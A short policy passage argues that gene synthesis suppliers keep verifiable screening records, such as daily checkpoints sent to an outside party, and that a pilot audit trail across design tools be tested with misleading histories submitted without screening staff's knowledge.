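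Gene synthesis screening also needs records that an inspector can trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) calls for outside tests of how suppliers perform in practice, but tests with planted orders can't show how a supplier handled real ones.

Universal screening should therefore come first, but the cheapest part of verifiable logging doesn't have to wait for it. Suppliers that must already keep records could send a daily checkpoint to an outside party at very little extra cost. An audit trail across every design tool would be a much larger investment with an uncertain benefit. A pilot of that trail should include testers who submit misleading histories. The suppliers should agree to the tests, but their screening staff shouldn't know which orders are tests.
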